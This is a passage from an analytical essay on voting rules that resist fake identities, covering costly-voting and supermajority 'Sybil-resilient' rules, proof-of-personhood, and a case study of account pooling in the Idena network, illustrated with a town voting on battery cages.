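They also found that no neutral, non-random rule has both properties, even if it only has to resist exact repeats of a voter's own ballot. Some rules do resist exact repeats, at least if the designer gives up full neutrality, but they give little protection. The result of one rule in their proofs depends only on which ballots were cast, not on how many times each was cast. Suppose a town may ban battery cages, sow stalls, both or neither, and bans a practice if more than half of the *distinct* ballots ask for it. Sixty residents want no bans and 40 want to ban only cages. Cages appear on one of the two distinct ballots, which is not more than half, so they stay. One of the 40 then opens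 a second account and votes to ban both cages and sow stalls. Cages now appear on two of the three distinct ballots, so the town bans them, although 60 of its 100 residents want no bans.

### When an extra vote costs something

Opening extra accounts takes time and sometimes money. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, showed that even a small cost greatly changes what is possible. Their model has two options, and each voter values a win for their own side at 1 and a loss at 0. The first vote is free, because everyone already has one account, and each further vote costs c. If c is 0.15, an extra vote costs 15 percent of what winning is worth to the voter.

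A rule is now false-name-proof if an extra vote never raises a voter's chance of winning by more than c. The best rule follows almost at once. A tie gives each side a chance of one half. A lead of one vote can add at most c to that, a lead of two can add at most 2c, and so on. So if both sides have at least one vote, a side that leads by d votes wins with probability

1/2 + c × d,

or with certainty once this reaches 1. A unanimous side always wins. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other neutral rule with both properties gives the leading side a better chance, whatever the vote count.

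With c at 0.15, a lead of one vote wins 65 percent of the time, two votes 80 percent, three votes 95 percent, and four or more always. Under simple majority, the first vote beyond a tie raises the chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so majority rule is safe only if an extra vote costs at least half of what winning is worth. The new rule spreads this increase over many votes. Turning a certain defeat into a certain win takes at least 1/c extra votes at a cost of c each, so it costs at least as much as the win is worth.

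The rule uses chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), a threshold that does not grow with the electorate. If voters decide independently and each favours the ban with the same probability, the lead tends to grow as the electorate does, so a near tie becomes less likely. Wagman and Conitzer proved that the probability of choosing the majority winner approaches 1 as the number of voters increases. The majority winner is the option that would win if every agent voted exactly once.

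The hardest case is an electorate in which each voter is equally likely to go either way. If c = 0.1, a lead of five votes is safe. With 100 voters, the lead is smaller than five about 38 percent of the time. This falls to about 4 percent with 10,000 voters and about 0.4 percent with a million. Even in those close votes, the leading side is still more likely to win. When extra votes are free, by contrast, a larger electorate makes things worse because it is less likely to be unanimous.

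This is a large improvement on the coin flip, and it doesn't require everyone to face the same cost, because the designer only has to know that no voter can get an extra vote for less than c. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) later extended the approach to arbitrary costs, which would cover cases where each additional account is harder to get than the last.

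But c is the price of a vote divided by the value of winning, and that value varies enormously among people who vote on moral questions. Suppose an account costs £1 and the designer assumes that no resident would pay more than £40 to get their way. Then c is 0.025, a lead of 20 votes is safe, and the 60 who want to keep the cages win for certain. If one of the other 40 would pay £10,000, he can spend £40 on 40 accounts, turn 60–40 against him into 80–60 in his favour, and win for certain. To guard against him, the designer would have to set c at 0.0001, and the 60 would then win with a probability of only 50.2 percent. The guarantee therefore holds only if the designer doesn't underestimate what the most committed resident would pay. The estimate would have to be cautious, since some Missourians crossed a river with tents and rifles to vote on slavery.

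The analysis is harder with three options, but Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule under the assumptions that each voter cares only about whether their favourite wins and that every option gets at least one vote. Oddly, an extra vote for one option can help another under this rule. If c is 0.3 and options A, B and C have 4, 2 and 1 votes, A is certain to win. If C gets one more vote, A's chance of winning falls to about 93 percent, and B and C each have a chance of about 3 percent. For four or more options, Wagman and Conitzer found no general formula, only a method for computing a good rule case by case.

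A designer can also tolerate some multiple voting instead of requiring strict false-name-proofness. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* takes this approach for votes between two options. In its model, each voter independently draws a random number of identities, and the designer can influence how many with hurdles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. The designer tries to make the right outcome likely and uses a statistical test to judge whether the observed result can be trusted. This approach suits a poll in which a few people on each side vote twice out of enthusiasm. If residents on both sides average one and a half votes, 60–40 becomes about 90–60, and the right side still wins. The approach suits the East India Company much less well, because the splitting there was not independent, and an organised campaign adds votes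 on one side only.

### When groups share the cost

So far each cheat has paid for his own votes, but everyone on his side benefits from them and may be willing to share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer give an example in which c is 0.15 and each side has two voters. If the two who favour A each cast an extra vote, the count goes from 2–2 to 4–2 and A's chance rises from 50 to 80 percent. Each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.3. Neither would have profited from buying a vote alone, because one extra vote is worth exactly what it costs.

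To stop this, a rule has to limit the gain from an extra vote much more tightly. If x people share the price of one vote, each pays c/x, so the vote may raise their chance by no more than c/x. The best rule under this limit gives a side that leads by x votes to y a chance of

1/2 + c/y + c/(y + 1) + … + c/(x − 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. The steps shrink as the numbers grow, since a larger side has more people to split the bill. For the town's 60–40 vote, the two rules compare like this:

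| Cost of an extra vote, as a share of what winning is worth | Chance that the 60 win if cheats pay alone | Chance that the 60 win if supporters share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 50.4% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 51.0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70.5% |

For the 60 to be sure of winning under the second rule, c would have to be about 1.22, so an extra account would have to cost more than the question is worth to anyone in town.

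A larger electorate doesn't help. When both sides are large, the sum in the formula is close to c times the natural logarithm of x/y, which depends on the ratio between the sides and not on the size of the lead. A vote of 600,000 to 400,000 is therefore hardly safer than one of 60 to 40. Wagman and Conitzer proved a general limit. If c is 0.1 and each voter favours the ban with some probability between one third and two thirds, then as the electorate grows, the rule picks the wrong side at least 40 percent of the time. At c = 0.01 the figure is at least 49 percent, so the vote has almost no effect.

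How much this matters depends on whether people can share costs. The model assumes that supporters can make binding deals and split the cost evenly. In practice each would rather let the others pay, and 400,000 strangers would find it hard to split the price of an account. A less pessimistic designer might assume that at most ten people can pool their money effectively. It would then be enough for each vote of the lead to add c/10 instead of c. With c at 0.1, a lead of 50 votes would be safe, and a large electorate would nearly always produce a lead at least that big.

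History doesn't entirely support that optimism, though. The secret societies in Missouri organised whole counties, and the factions in the East India Company borrowed more than any single proprietor would have risked. People with strong moral convictions seem especially good at resisting the temptation to free-ride. The right-hand column of the table is the relevant one for a designer who expects an organised campaign.

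### Choosing which practices to ban

All these rules treat the options alike. Some questions have a natural default, and a rule that may favour it can work without coin flips. Suppose the town has a list of farming practices and can ban any set of them. A resident's preferences are *separable* if, for each practice, adding it to the set of bans always makes the set better for her or always makes it worse, regardless of which others the town bans.

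Bonifacio and Fioravanti recount an earlier result by Fioravanti and Jordi Massó about rules that are false-name-proof, give nobody a reason to misreport, and allow any set of practices to be banned. Under the only rules that meet all three conditions, each practice is banned either if at least one vote is cast against it or only if every vote is.

Any threshold between one vote and unanimity gives somebody a reason to open a second account. Suppose a ban needs q votes out of n, where 1 < q < n. If the ban has q − 1 votes, a supporter can pass it by casting an extra ballot, unless the extra ballot raises the threshold. If an extra ballot does raise the threshold, an opponent can use one to block a ban that has exactly q votes. The poll's designer can prevent one of these manipulations but not both. Neither works at the extremes. If one vote is enough, a supporter's first ballot passes the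 ban, and extra ballots from either side change nothing. If the vote must be unanimous, an opponent's first ballot blocks the ban, and extra ballots again have no effect.

So fake identities are worthless under these rules because one real vote already has all the power there is. In the town, the first rule bans battery cages if a single resident out of 100 objects to them, and the second keeps them if a single resident doesn't. Neither rule depends at all on whether the split is 60–40 or 99–1. The designer settles most moral questions in advance by choosing the default, since in any sizeable group at least one person will disagree. (A supermajority requirement lies between the extremes, so it needs some limit on the number of fake voters.)

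One of these defaults looks right for some practices. A research team might reasonably agree not to run an experiment on its own members if any one of them refuses. But that is because each member has a claim not to be experimented on without consent, which would hold equally if they voted in person and fake accounts were impossible. False-name-proofness is an added benefit. Where people disagree about what the default should be, as they do about battery cages, choosing one because it resists fake accounts decides the matter in one side's favor for a reason unrelated to the hens.

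Separable preferences are also a substantial assumption. Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention a member of a university hiring committee who would be delighted to get either of two professors but thinks hiring both would throw the department into chaos. Suppose one vote is enough for an appointment and her colleagues vote for the second professor. If she votes for the first, the department hires both, and she would have done better not to vote, so the rule no longer satisfies voluntary participation.

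Their 2025 results show that the problem extends beyond this example. If voters may have any preferences over sets, no deterministic rule meets five conditions together: it resists repeated ballots, satisfies voluntary participation, allows every set to win, treats the items on the list alike, and uses only each voter's favourite set. Some rules do meet all five if preferences are separable. But if even one preference that isn't separable is also allowed, at least one of those rules will give somebody a reason not to vote. This leaves open whether others among them would still meet all five conditions.

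Moral packages often have this form. A resident may want the town to ban battery cages only if it also stops shops from selling eggs from hens caged elsewhere, since otherwise the hens would suffer in the next county instead. She can't express this if the town votes on the two bans separately. She can if it holds a yes-or-no vote on the whole package, but that vote again has only two options, so the organisers must either favour one of them or accept the coin flip.

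### When the extra voters are real

Formally, the results carry over completely to bringing in real voters, because the theorems concern ballots. In the proof for two options, an extra ballot for the ban has the same effect whether it comes from a resident's second account or from a newcomer he brought to town. Suppose a designer wants a neutral rule under which nobody gains by bringing in real people who vote as he does, and nobody does better by staying away. These requirements yield the same two inequalities, so a vote of 99 to 1 again ends in a coin flip.

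Ignoring a second ballot from the same person loses nothing of value, but ignoring a second person's ballot because she agrees with the first takes away her say. Under the coin-flip rule, once one resident has voted each way, the other 98 have no influence on the result. When identities can be faked, they lose that influence because the organisers can't tell who is real. If the organisers know that the newcomers are real, they lose it to stop people from gaining allies. This conflicts with the fairness view, which values majority rule because it gives each resident an equal say. The rule also conflicts with the view of votes as evidence, because it discards the strong evidence of 99 independent judgements against one.

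Real newcomers also change the standard for a correct result. With fake identities, the rule for costly votes is good because it nearly always finds the option that would win if every agent voted once. If the 40 instead bring in 21 real people who will live in the town, every agent does vote once, the ban wins 61–60, and the rule has nothing to correct. Anyone who calls this result wrong has to explain why the newcomers should not count. That is the boundary problem again, and no counting rule settles it.

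The assumptions about cost are also less likely to hold. In the basic model, the person who adds votes bears their whole cost. But a real newcomer who shares his preferences may be able to pay him back, as a settler might repay her fare from her first harvest. The version with shared costs is therefore the relevant one, and its results were poor. A newcomer can also vote again next year. If she votes in twenty polls that matter equally to the person who brought her, each extra vote costs a twentieth of what it cost to bring her.

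However, real newcomers are less dependable than fake accounts because they can change their minds. A clerk holding £500 of borrowed stock could in principle vote for Sulivan after all. If each newcomer has a three in four chance of voting as the organiser hopes, four newcomers give him an expected three votes for his side and one against, a net gain of two. Each useful vote then costs twice as much as it would if every newcomer were reliable. This disadvantage disappears if new agents are certain to share their maker's preferences. It also doesn't affect the proof, because false-name-proofness has to hold for the most reliable allies as well as the average ones.

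The most serious change is to the lower bound on cost, because everything Wagman and Conitzer recovered depends on c being greater than zero. A fake account produces only votes, so its cost is a net loss to the person who opens it, but a real agent can also work. Most of the settlers in Kansas came for land and would have come without any election, and a worker hired by an employer who needs labour may cover her own cost before the first poll. The extra vote then costs the organiser nothing, or even comes with a profit. If the designer still insists on a neutral rule that gives the organiser no reason to add voters, c has to be set at zero, and a coin flip again decides every vote that is not unanimous.

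## Communities with fake members: requiring more than a bare majority

The rules for anonymous polls are designed to make extra accounts useless. A town could instead accept some fake accounts, as long as they can't do much harm. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) take this approach in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*. They assume that identity checks can reduce the number of fake voters but never remove them all, and ask how a group should then count its votes.

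Their answer gives up neutrality. One of the options is always the status quo, and it stays in place unless a proposal wins by more than a bare majority. Conitzer's theorem, which leaves neutral rules with little better than a coin flip, therefore doesn't apply. A resident may still gain from a second account. If a ban on battery cages needs more than 60 percent of the votes and has exactly 60 out of 100, a supporter who opens one more account makes it 61 out of 101, and the ban passes. So the rule is not false-name-proof, but it can offer two guarantees about the result:

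- *Safety.* Fake voters cannot change the status quo against the genuine voters' will. If a proposal passes, a majority of the genuine voters supported it.
- *Liveness.* Genuine voters can still change the status quo. However the fake voters cast their ballots, the proposal passes if enough genuine voters support it.

Safety and liveness are each easy to achieve alone. A town that never changes anything is safe, and simple majority rule is live whenever genuine voters outnumber fake ones. Liveness is a weak requirement, since a rule meets it even if a change passes only when every genuine voter supports it.

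### The one-third limit

Suppose that everyone votes, a share s of the voters is fake, and a proposal needs more than 1/2 + d of all the votes to pass.

The worst case for safety is that every fake voter supports the proposal. If exactly half of the genuine voters support it too, they are not a majority, so it must fail. Its share of the vote is

(1 − s)/2 + s = 1/2 + s/2,

and the threshold must be at least this high. The margin d therefore has to be at least s/2.

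The worst case for liveness is that every fake voter opposes the proposal. If the genuine voters all support it, it gets 1 − s of the vote. This has to exceed 1/2 + d, so d must be less than 1/2 − s. Together the two conditions are

s/2 ≤ d < 1/2 − s,

and some d satisfies both only if s is less than one third.

Shahaf and colleagues reach the same limits. They prove that no margin below s/2 is safe and that a rule with a margin of exactly s/2 is live if and only if s is below one third.

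Suppose a poll has 100 accounts, of which 20 are fake and 80 belong to residents. To be safe, the threshold must be 60 percent. If all 20 fakes support the ban, it still needs votes from more than 40 residents, a majority of them. If all 20 oppose it, the ban needs more than 60 of the 80 residents, which is demanding but possible. With 40 fakes and 60 residents, the threshold must be at least 70 percent to be safe. Residents make up only 60 percent of that electorate, so the fakes can block any proposal by voting against it.

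| Share of voters who are fake | Lowest safe threshold | Share of genuine voters a proposal must exceed if every fake opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 52% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 40% | 70% | impossible |

With 40 fakes, no rule for counting votes can guarantee both safety and liveness. Suppose the result is 60 votes for the ban and 40 against. If all 60 residents voted for the ban and the fakes voted against it, liveness requires it to pass. If the 40 fakes and 20 residents voted for it and the other 40 residents voted against it, safety requires it to fail. The organisers have the same count in both cases, so any rule must give the same result in both.

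### What a higher threshold does to the price of a result

Under simple majority, the losing side needs only one more new voter than the margin, whatever the size of the electorate. A higher threshold changes this for people who want to overturn the status quo. If m of n genuine voters support a proposal that needs more than a share t of the votes, its supporters must add more than

(t × n − m)/(1 − t)

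fake voters. With a threshold of 60 percent, the 40 residents who want the ban need 51 fake accounts instead of 21. The difference is much greater in the city of a million that splits almost evenly. If 499,990 people support the ban, 21 fake accounts would pass it under simple majority, but a 60 percent threshold raises the number to 250,026.

This protection works only against fake supporters of a change. If 600,010 people in the city support the ban, it would pass by ten votes, but 17 fake opponents are enough to block it. An agent who wants to keep the status quo needs very few fake members when the vote is close to the threshold.

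### Virtual votes for people who stay at home

The one-third limit assumes that every genuine member votes, which is unrealistic. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, mention a vote on part of the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5 percent of about 64,000 eligible people voted. But whoever runs fake accounts will make sure that all of them vote.

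Their rule adds *virtual votes* for the status quo to the ballots cast, then takes a simple majority, with ties going to the status quo. If everyone votes, this is the same as raising the threshold. With 20 virtual votes added to 100 ballots cast, 60 votes for a ban tie with the 40 against plus the 20 virtual votes, so the ban needs 61. One virtual vote per fake voter is enough for safety, because each cancels one fake vote for change.

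One of their examples has five voters, three genuine and two fake. If all three genuine voters prefer the status quo but two stay at home, the fakes win the vote for the proposal 2–1. If the organisers add two virtual votes for the status quo, it wins 3–2.

Two virtual votes are enough here only because the one genuine voter who turned up voted for the status quo. If she had voted for the proposal while the two at home opposed it, the count would have been 3–0, and the organisers would have needed three virtual votes. To be safe in every case, they need one virtual vote for each fake voter and one for each absentee, or one fewer in total if the number of genuine voters is odd.

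That makes change very hard. Write a for the share of the electorate who are genuine voters staying at home. A proposal that every active genuine voter supports gets 1 − s − a. If the fakes oppose it, it faces their share s plus virtual votes worth s + a. So the rule is both safe and live only if

1 − s − a > 2s + a, or 3s + 2a < 1.

If 10 of 100 accounts are fake, 60 residents vote and 30 stay at home, the condition holds, since 0.3 + 0.6 is less than 1. But the organisers have to add 40 virtual votes, and if the fake accounts oppose the ban, it needs support from 56 of the 60 residents who voted. In the five-voter example, the condition fails badly. The virtual votes still protect the status quo, but the genuine voter who turned up could not change it by herself.

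Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule does better, with an argument like the one for the 60–40 count. Suppose that 20 accounts are fake, 50 residents vote and 30 stay at home, and the count is 50 for the ban and 20 against. The same ballots could have come from two different situations. In the first, all 50 voting residents support the ban and the 20 fakes oppose it. In the second, the 20 fakes and 30 residents voted for the ban, 20 residents voted against it, and the 30 at home also oppose it, so residents oppose the ban by 50 to 30.

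(They also give an electorate with 20 percent fakes and 20 percent absentees as one that can have both guarantees. That looks like a slip, because 3s + 2a is then exactly 1, and their own theorem requires it to be less.)

The condition is much easier to meet if absentees have the same mix of opinions as the people who vote. Organisers then need virtual votes only for the fakes, and the condition becomes 3s + a < 1, which is the old one-third limit applied to the ballots instead of the whole electorate. In the example with 10 fakes and 60 active residents, the ban needs 41 of the 60 instead of 56. With random abstention, the voters who turn up may still be unrepresentative, but the chance of this shrinks quickly as their number grows. Random abstention is a large assumption for moral questions, though. In Kansas, many eligible voters stayed away because armed men frightened them, and those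 voters were hardly a random sample.

Another way to deal with absentees is proxy voting, in which each absentee passes her vote to the active voter whose view is closest to hers. On a yes-or-no question, this has the same effect as voting herself, provided that each side has at least one active voter. The condition is again s < 1/3, however many people stay at home. In the same example, the ban would need 56 of all 90 residents, or about 62 percent.

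The gain depends on absentees choosing their proxies well, which Meir and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. The assumption would fail if someone used a fake account to pose as a supporter of a ban on hen cages, collected votes from residents who wanted the ban, and then voted against it.

### Votes on a number, and votes on several options

Some moral decisions involve choosing an amount. Suppose the law requires 500 square centimetres of floor space per hen, and the town votes on a new minimum. Each voter names a figure and prefers results closer to it. Without fake voters, the town could adopt the median, the middle figure when the ballots are sorted from lowest to highest. But fake voters can push the median up or down, and the organisers don't know which.

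Under Shahaf and colleagues' rule, the organisers compare the median ballot with the current figure. If the median is higher, they assume the worst case, in which all the fakes want a huge increase. They remove the highest share s of the ballots and take the median of the rest. If the new median is still above the current figure, the town adopts it, and otherwise nothing changes. If the first median is below the current figure, they do the same with the lowest ballots.

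Suppose 20 of 100 ballots are for 500, 25 for 600, 35 for 750 and 20 for 2,000. The median is 750. If 20 percent of the ballots are fake, the organisers remove the 20 highest, and the median of the remaining 80 is 600. The town adopts 600, the largest increase it can be sure the genuine voters' median supports. Adding 20 virtual votes for 500 gives the same result.

Virtual votes work less well when people choose one of several options and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose 40 residents support a ban on cages, 39 residents and 21 fakes support a tax on them, and nobody votes for the status quo. The tax gets 60 votes, although more residents support the ban. Stopping the tax takes 60 virtual votes for the status quo, but then even 79 unanimous residents could not change the status quo if the 21 fakes voted to keep it. A supermajority rule avoids this problem. With 21 percent fakes,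 an option needs more than 60.5 percent of all votes, so the tax narrowly fails and the status quo remains.

### When the status quo is the wrong being voted on

All of these rules make it harder to end a practice than to continue it. Battery cages are legal in the town, so the extra margin protects the cages. With 20 fakes among 100 accounts, 60 of the 80 residents might want a ban and still lose. The rule guarantees that the town never adopts a ban that most residents don't want, but the town will sometimes keep cages that three quarters of them think are cruel. That's reasonable if a mistaken ban would be much worse than a mistaken failure to ban, but people who want the ban will usually think the failure would be much worse.

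The objection to supermajority rules is older than the problem of fake accounts. In *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that such rules favour one set of judgments, usually those that support the status quo. A high threshold for amending a constitution makes it more stable but also risks entrenching bad norms. In his New Republic review of her work, *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, Adrian Vermeule takes her findings to suggest that supermajority rules are suspect wherever voters are supposed to have equal political dignity.

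One reply is that a higher threshold still treats every voter alike. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that such rules satisfy May's anonymity condition and break only neutrality. This answers the charge that the rule ranks people, but it still ranks their moral views, and someone who loses with 74 percent of the town's residents behind her is unlikely to be satisfied by that distinction.

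People who complain about a high threshold often want one when the positions are reversed. Schwartzberg observes in *Counting the Many* that those who lose under supermajority rule complain of its bias, while those who believe a majority has violated their rights look to it for protection. If the town had already banned cages, the same 60 percent threshold would protect the hens from farmers with fake accounts. But the hens get that protection only after the reformers have passed the ban, which itself takes 60 percent of the vote.

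Even in a community without fakes, favouring the status quo helps people plan their lives. Schwartzberg herself accepts that this justifies some bias towards it, as Posner notes in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*. He objects that her alternative, which for constitutional amendments includes majority votes at two separate times, also favours the status quo. A farmer who has just paid for cages has a fair claim to some notice, but the town could meet that claim without a higher threshold by phasing the cages out over several years.

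Shapiro and Talmon (2019) give the fullest defence of the status quo in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*. They argue that every choice starts from the present state of affairs, so voters are comparing transitions from it. They also object to ballots that offer only a closed list of changes, because whoever draws up the list has vetoed the status quo for everyone. These are good arguments for always including the status quo on the ballot, but they don't justify giving it 20 extra votes. The only reason for those votes is the presence of fake members.

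Shapiro and Talmon also note that if a proposal for new legislation fails, its supporters can return with a better one. This makes wrongly rejecting a proposal less serious, at least for the voters. But a later vote doesn't help the hens that live and die in cages before it. And if the fake members are still on the roll, the better proposal will have to meet the same threshold.

A more radical reply is to choose a different default, since the mathematics doesn't require the protected option to be the status quo. The town could make cages illegal unless more than 60 percent vote to allow them, and fake voters then couldn't bring cages back against the residents' will. That would make sense if wrongly allowing cages is worse than wrongly banning them. But somebody has to decide which mistake is worse, and if the town votes on that, the vote needs its own default. Using the status quo is more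 practical because it is usually clear what it is, so nobody has to choose it.

The status quo isn't always clear, though, and people can manipulate it. Before 1854, slavery was banned in Kansas, so under a supermajority rule, slaveholders would have needed the extra votes to allow it. The Kansas-Nebraska Act repealed the ban and put nothing in its place. For new legislation, Shapiro and Talmon recommend using the "null alternative" of having no law on the subject as the status quo. But with no law, slaveholders could keep bringing enslaved people into the territory, so free-state settlers would have needed the supermajority to stop them. Congress would have shifted this burden to the settlers without a vote in Kansas.

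None of these replies removes the objection, but it is weaker when there are fewer fakes. With 2 percent fakes, the safe threshold is 51 percent, and a ban that 53 percent of residents support will pass, which few reformers would strongly object to. With 20 or 30 percent fakes, the bias is severe, and a town that cares about getting moral questions right has a strong reason to remove fakes from the roll before it votes.

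### Estimating the number of fakes

The organisers need an estimate of s to set the threshold. Shahaf and colleagues suggest choosing voters at random and checking whether they are genuine, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles. Sampling makes a thorough check practical, because the organisers can visit 50 people at home even if they can't visit 5,000.

Organisers have to allow for the chance that a sample contains unusually few fakes. Suppose they check 50 accounts and find five fakes, or 10 percent. If the true share were 20 percent, a sample of 50 would still contain five or fewer fakes about one time in twenty. Organisers who want to be 95 percent sure the threshold is high enough should therefore assume that about 20 percent of accounts are fake and set it at 60 percent rather than 55. If they check 500 accounts and find 50 fakes, they can lower the threshold to a little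 over 56 percent.

Meir and colleagues point out that overestimating s keeps the rule safe. But it also reduces liveness, which gives defenders of the status quo another way to cheat. They can open fake accounts that are easy to detect, so that the organisers find some in the sample and raise the threshold for everybody. Convincing fakes have the opposite effect. If half of them pass the check, the organisers will underestimate s by half and set the threshold too low.

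Organisers should also close the roll before sampling it, since otherwise someone can open new accounts between the sample and the vote. For the same reason, Parliament made East India Company proprietors hold their stock for months before voting. But closing the roll only helps if the share of fakes is still below one third at that point.

In a town of 100 residents, 50 fake accounts are enough to make up one third of the voters. If an account costs £1, anyone who prefers the status quo can buy a veto for £50. If the organisers raise the threshold towards 100 percent as the number of fakes grows, the vote remains safe but any change becomes impossible. If they leave the threshold at 60 percent, the 40 residents who want the ban can pass it with 51 fakes. So when an agent can add voters without limit, the town loses either liveness or safety. The method needs something outside the voting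 rule to keep s down.

Many systems assume that bad identities stay below some fixed share. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) contrasts this assumption with algorithms that enforce the limit by requiring resources for each identity. Changing the weight of each vote is no substitute for enforcing that limit. Some blockchain communities, which vote with digital tokens, try to restrain rich members by giving each additional token less voting power than the last. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that a large holder can get around a whole class of such formulas by splitting tokens among many accounts, much as East India proprietors split their stock.

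The computer scientist John Douceur proved an early result about fake identities in 2002. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises it as showing that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent attacks that use fake ones except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. As an alternative to a central authority, *Federated Assemblies* (2024) proposes building large electorates from small local communities whose members know each other to be genuine, with communities joining together only if they trust one another. A whole community might still vouch for people who don't exist, as the precincts in McGee County, Kansas, did in 1857.

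## One verified human, one vote: the Idena network and personhood credentials

To keep fakes below a third of its roll, a community has to make voter accounts harder to create than email addresses. *Proof of personhood* systems attempt this by giving each human one credential without necessarily learning who that human is. An electoral roll also aims at one entry per person, but officials compile it by recording names and addresses. A proof-of-personhood system tries to establish only that a living human is behind an account and that the same human isn't behind another one. If it works, a resident can get a second vote on battery cages only by finding another person.

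Some of these systems scan irises, some rely on identity documents, and some ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. Idena uses puzzles and runs on a blockchain, a ledger that its users' computers maintain together. Its developers, who launched it in August 2019, wanted every member to have one vote and an equal share of newly issued tokens. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, but the study mostly describes how the plan failed.

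### Everyone solves puzzles at once

Joining Idena works like this:

1. A newcomer gets an invitation from an existing member.
2. Every one to three weeks, all members log on at the same hour, wherever they live.
3. Each has two minutes to solve six puzzles. A puzzle shows a set of pictures in two different orders. In one order they tell a story that a human can follow, and in the other they make no sense. Other members make the puzzles, starting from two random words.
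4. The members then compare answers, and the answer that a large majority gives counts as correct.
5. After a few successful sessions the newcomer's account gets a vote, and after four it reaches the full status of "human". She has to keep passing, because an account that misses or fails several sessions loses its status.

The puzzles are meant to keep out software, and the fixed hour keeps out people with several accounts, since nobody can easily solve two sets of puzzles in the same two minutes. Ohlhaver and colleagues think that a few quick members managed two accounts and a very few managed three, but they base this estimate on anecdotes.

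Idena also has a safeguard against selling accounts. A fifth of everything an account earns stays locked in it as a deposit. Anyone with the account's secret key can withdraw the deposit, but this destroys the account's verified status. Buying an account is therefore very risky, because the seller still knows the key and can empty the account once paid. The older the account, the more the seller can take.

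### Who controlled the accounts

Ohlhaver and colleagues used Idena's public record of transactions, discussions among its members, and private messages from people who ran *pools*, groups of accounts under one operator. For the first year and a half, the evidence is anecdotal. Batches of accounts sent their earnings to the same address at the same time, and the money then went to exchanges and never came back. Some people modified the software so that users could attend sessions without seeing their account's key. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part for payment in local currency, or to find others who would.

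In March 2021 a change in Idena's rules made pools visible, so the authors could count them. They checked all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts for signs that the operator held the members' keys. One sign was that many accounts joined or left a pool at the same time or in immediate succession. Another was that members handed over money they had earned before joining, when the operator had not yet done anything for them. All 31 pools showed such signs, with minor exceptions in two. The authors then traced payments between pools and concluded that 23 operators ran all 31.

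In May 2022 these 23 operators made up less than 0.6 percent of the network's distinct participants but controlled at least 40 percent of the accounts and about 48 percent of the rewards. The three largest had about 19 percent of the accounts and 24 percent of the rewards.

The paper calls the people behind these accounts puppets. Some didn't know their account had a key, and others had seen the key without understanding what it was for. One Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part. The paper could not establish whether anyone had paid the children or whether they thought it was a game.

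The evidence that operators held the keys is strong, but it is harder to show that the members were puppets. The transactions would look the same if a member had knowingly hired someone to run her account, and some operators said they offered that service. The researchers argue that a business of this size would have produced advertisements and complaints, and they found neither. That is suggestive, but they did not search the community's channels systematically, and unhappy customers in Indonesia might have complained elsewhere. The best-supported figure is smaller. Two operators, one Russian and one Indonesian, together had about 14 percent of the accounts and said openly that they paid people to take the tests. But the researchers did not examine 84 mid-sized pools, which had another 21.5 percent of the accounts.

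Operators could profit by hiring people. An account earned between $1.60 and $98 per session, with a median of $14. According to the study, the median wage was $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. If a session takes half an hour including preparation, an operator who pays those wages spends 36 cents or $1.09 and takes in at least $1.60, before the cost of running a computer for the account. He can use the profit to hire more people. Since an extra account could make money, voting rules that rely on extra votes being costly would not help.

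Operators were creating voters as well as buying votes. Idena was open to anyone in the world, and most of the people they hired would presumably never have joined otherwise. Solving the puzzles showed that these people were human, but not that they had any stake in the network's decisions. The town would have the same problem if it let any verified human vote on its cages, so it would need to check residence as well.

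### How the countermeasures fared

The deposit seems to have discouraged the sale of accounts, at least in the period the study covers. The regular sessions also made buying less attractive, because a buyer had to keep passing the tests to keep the account. But an operator who couldn't safely buy an account could pay someone to keep one going and take the tests.

In December 2020 the developers began watermarking the puzzles with Idena's web address, partly to alert puppets to what they were taking part in. Few people reacted. Some may have been unable to read the address or had no reason to care, and operators could easily replace anyone who reacted.

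The members considered expelling the known pools, but expected them to return in disguise. In March 2021 they decided to allow pools openly instead. Under this system, called delegation, an operator could run one computer for a whole pool instead of one for each account, and members no longer had to give him their keys. In return, the whole pool had a single vote. The authors express the saving in a formula. Suppose that each of a accounts earns r per session and costs t in working time, and that running a computer costs n. The operator's profit was

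a(r − t − n)

before the change and

a(r − t) − n

after it. With 500 accounts, he saves the cost of 499 computers. Large pools, those with more than 15 accounts, grew from 22 percent of all accounts in June 2021 to 61 percent in May 2022, and their operators mostly kept the keys anyway. By then the network looked like this (the small pools' shares of rewards and votes are what the other two groups leave over):

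| Type of account, May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In large pools | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Delegation made pools more profitable but limited their voting power. If every account had kept its own vote, the 23 operators would have controlled about 40 percent of the votes, above the one-third limit for fakes. Because each pool had only one vote, the independent members could still change the rules. They made rewards depend partly on the size of a member's deposit, which reduced the incentive to hire puppets but abandoned the principle of equal rewards.

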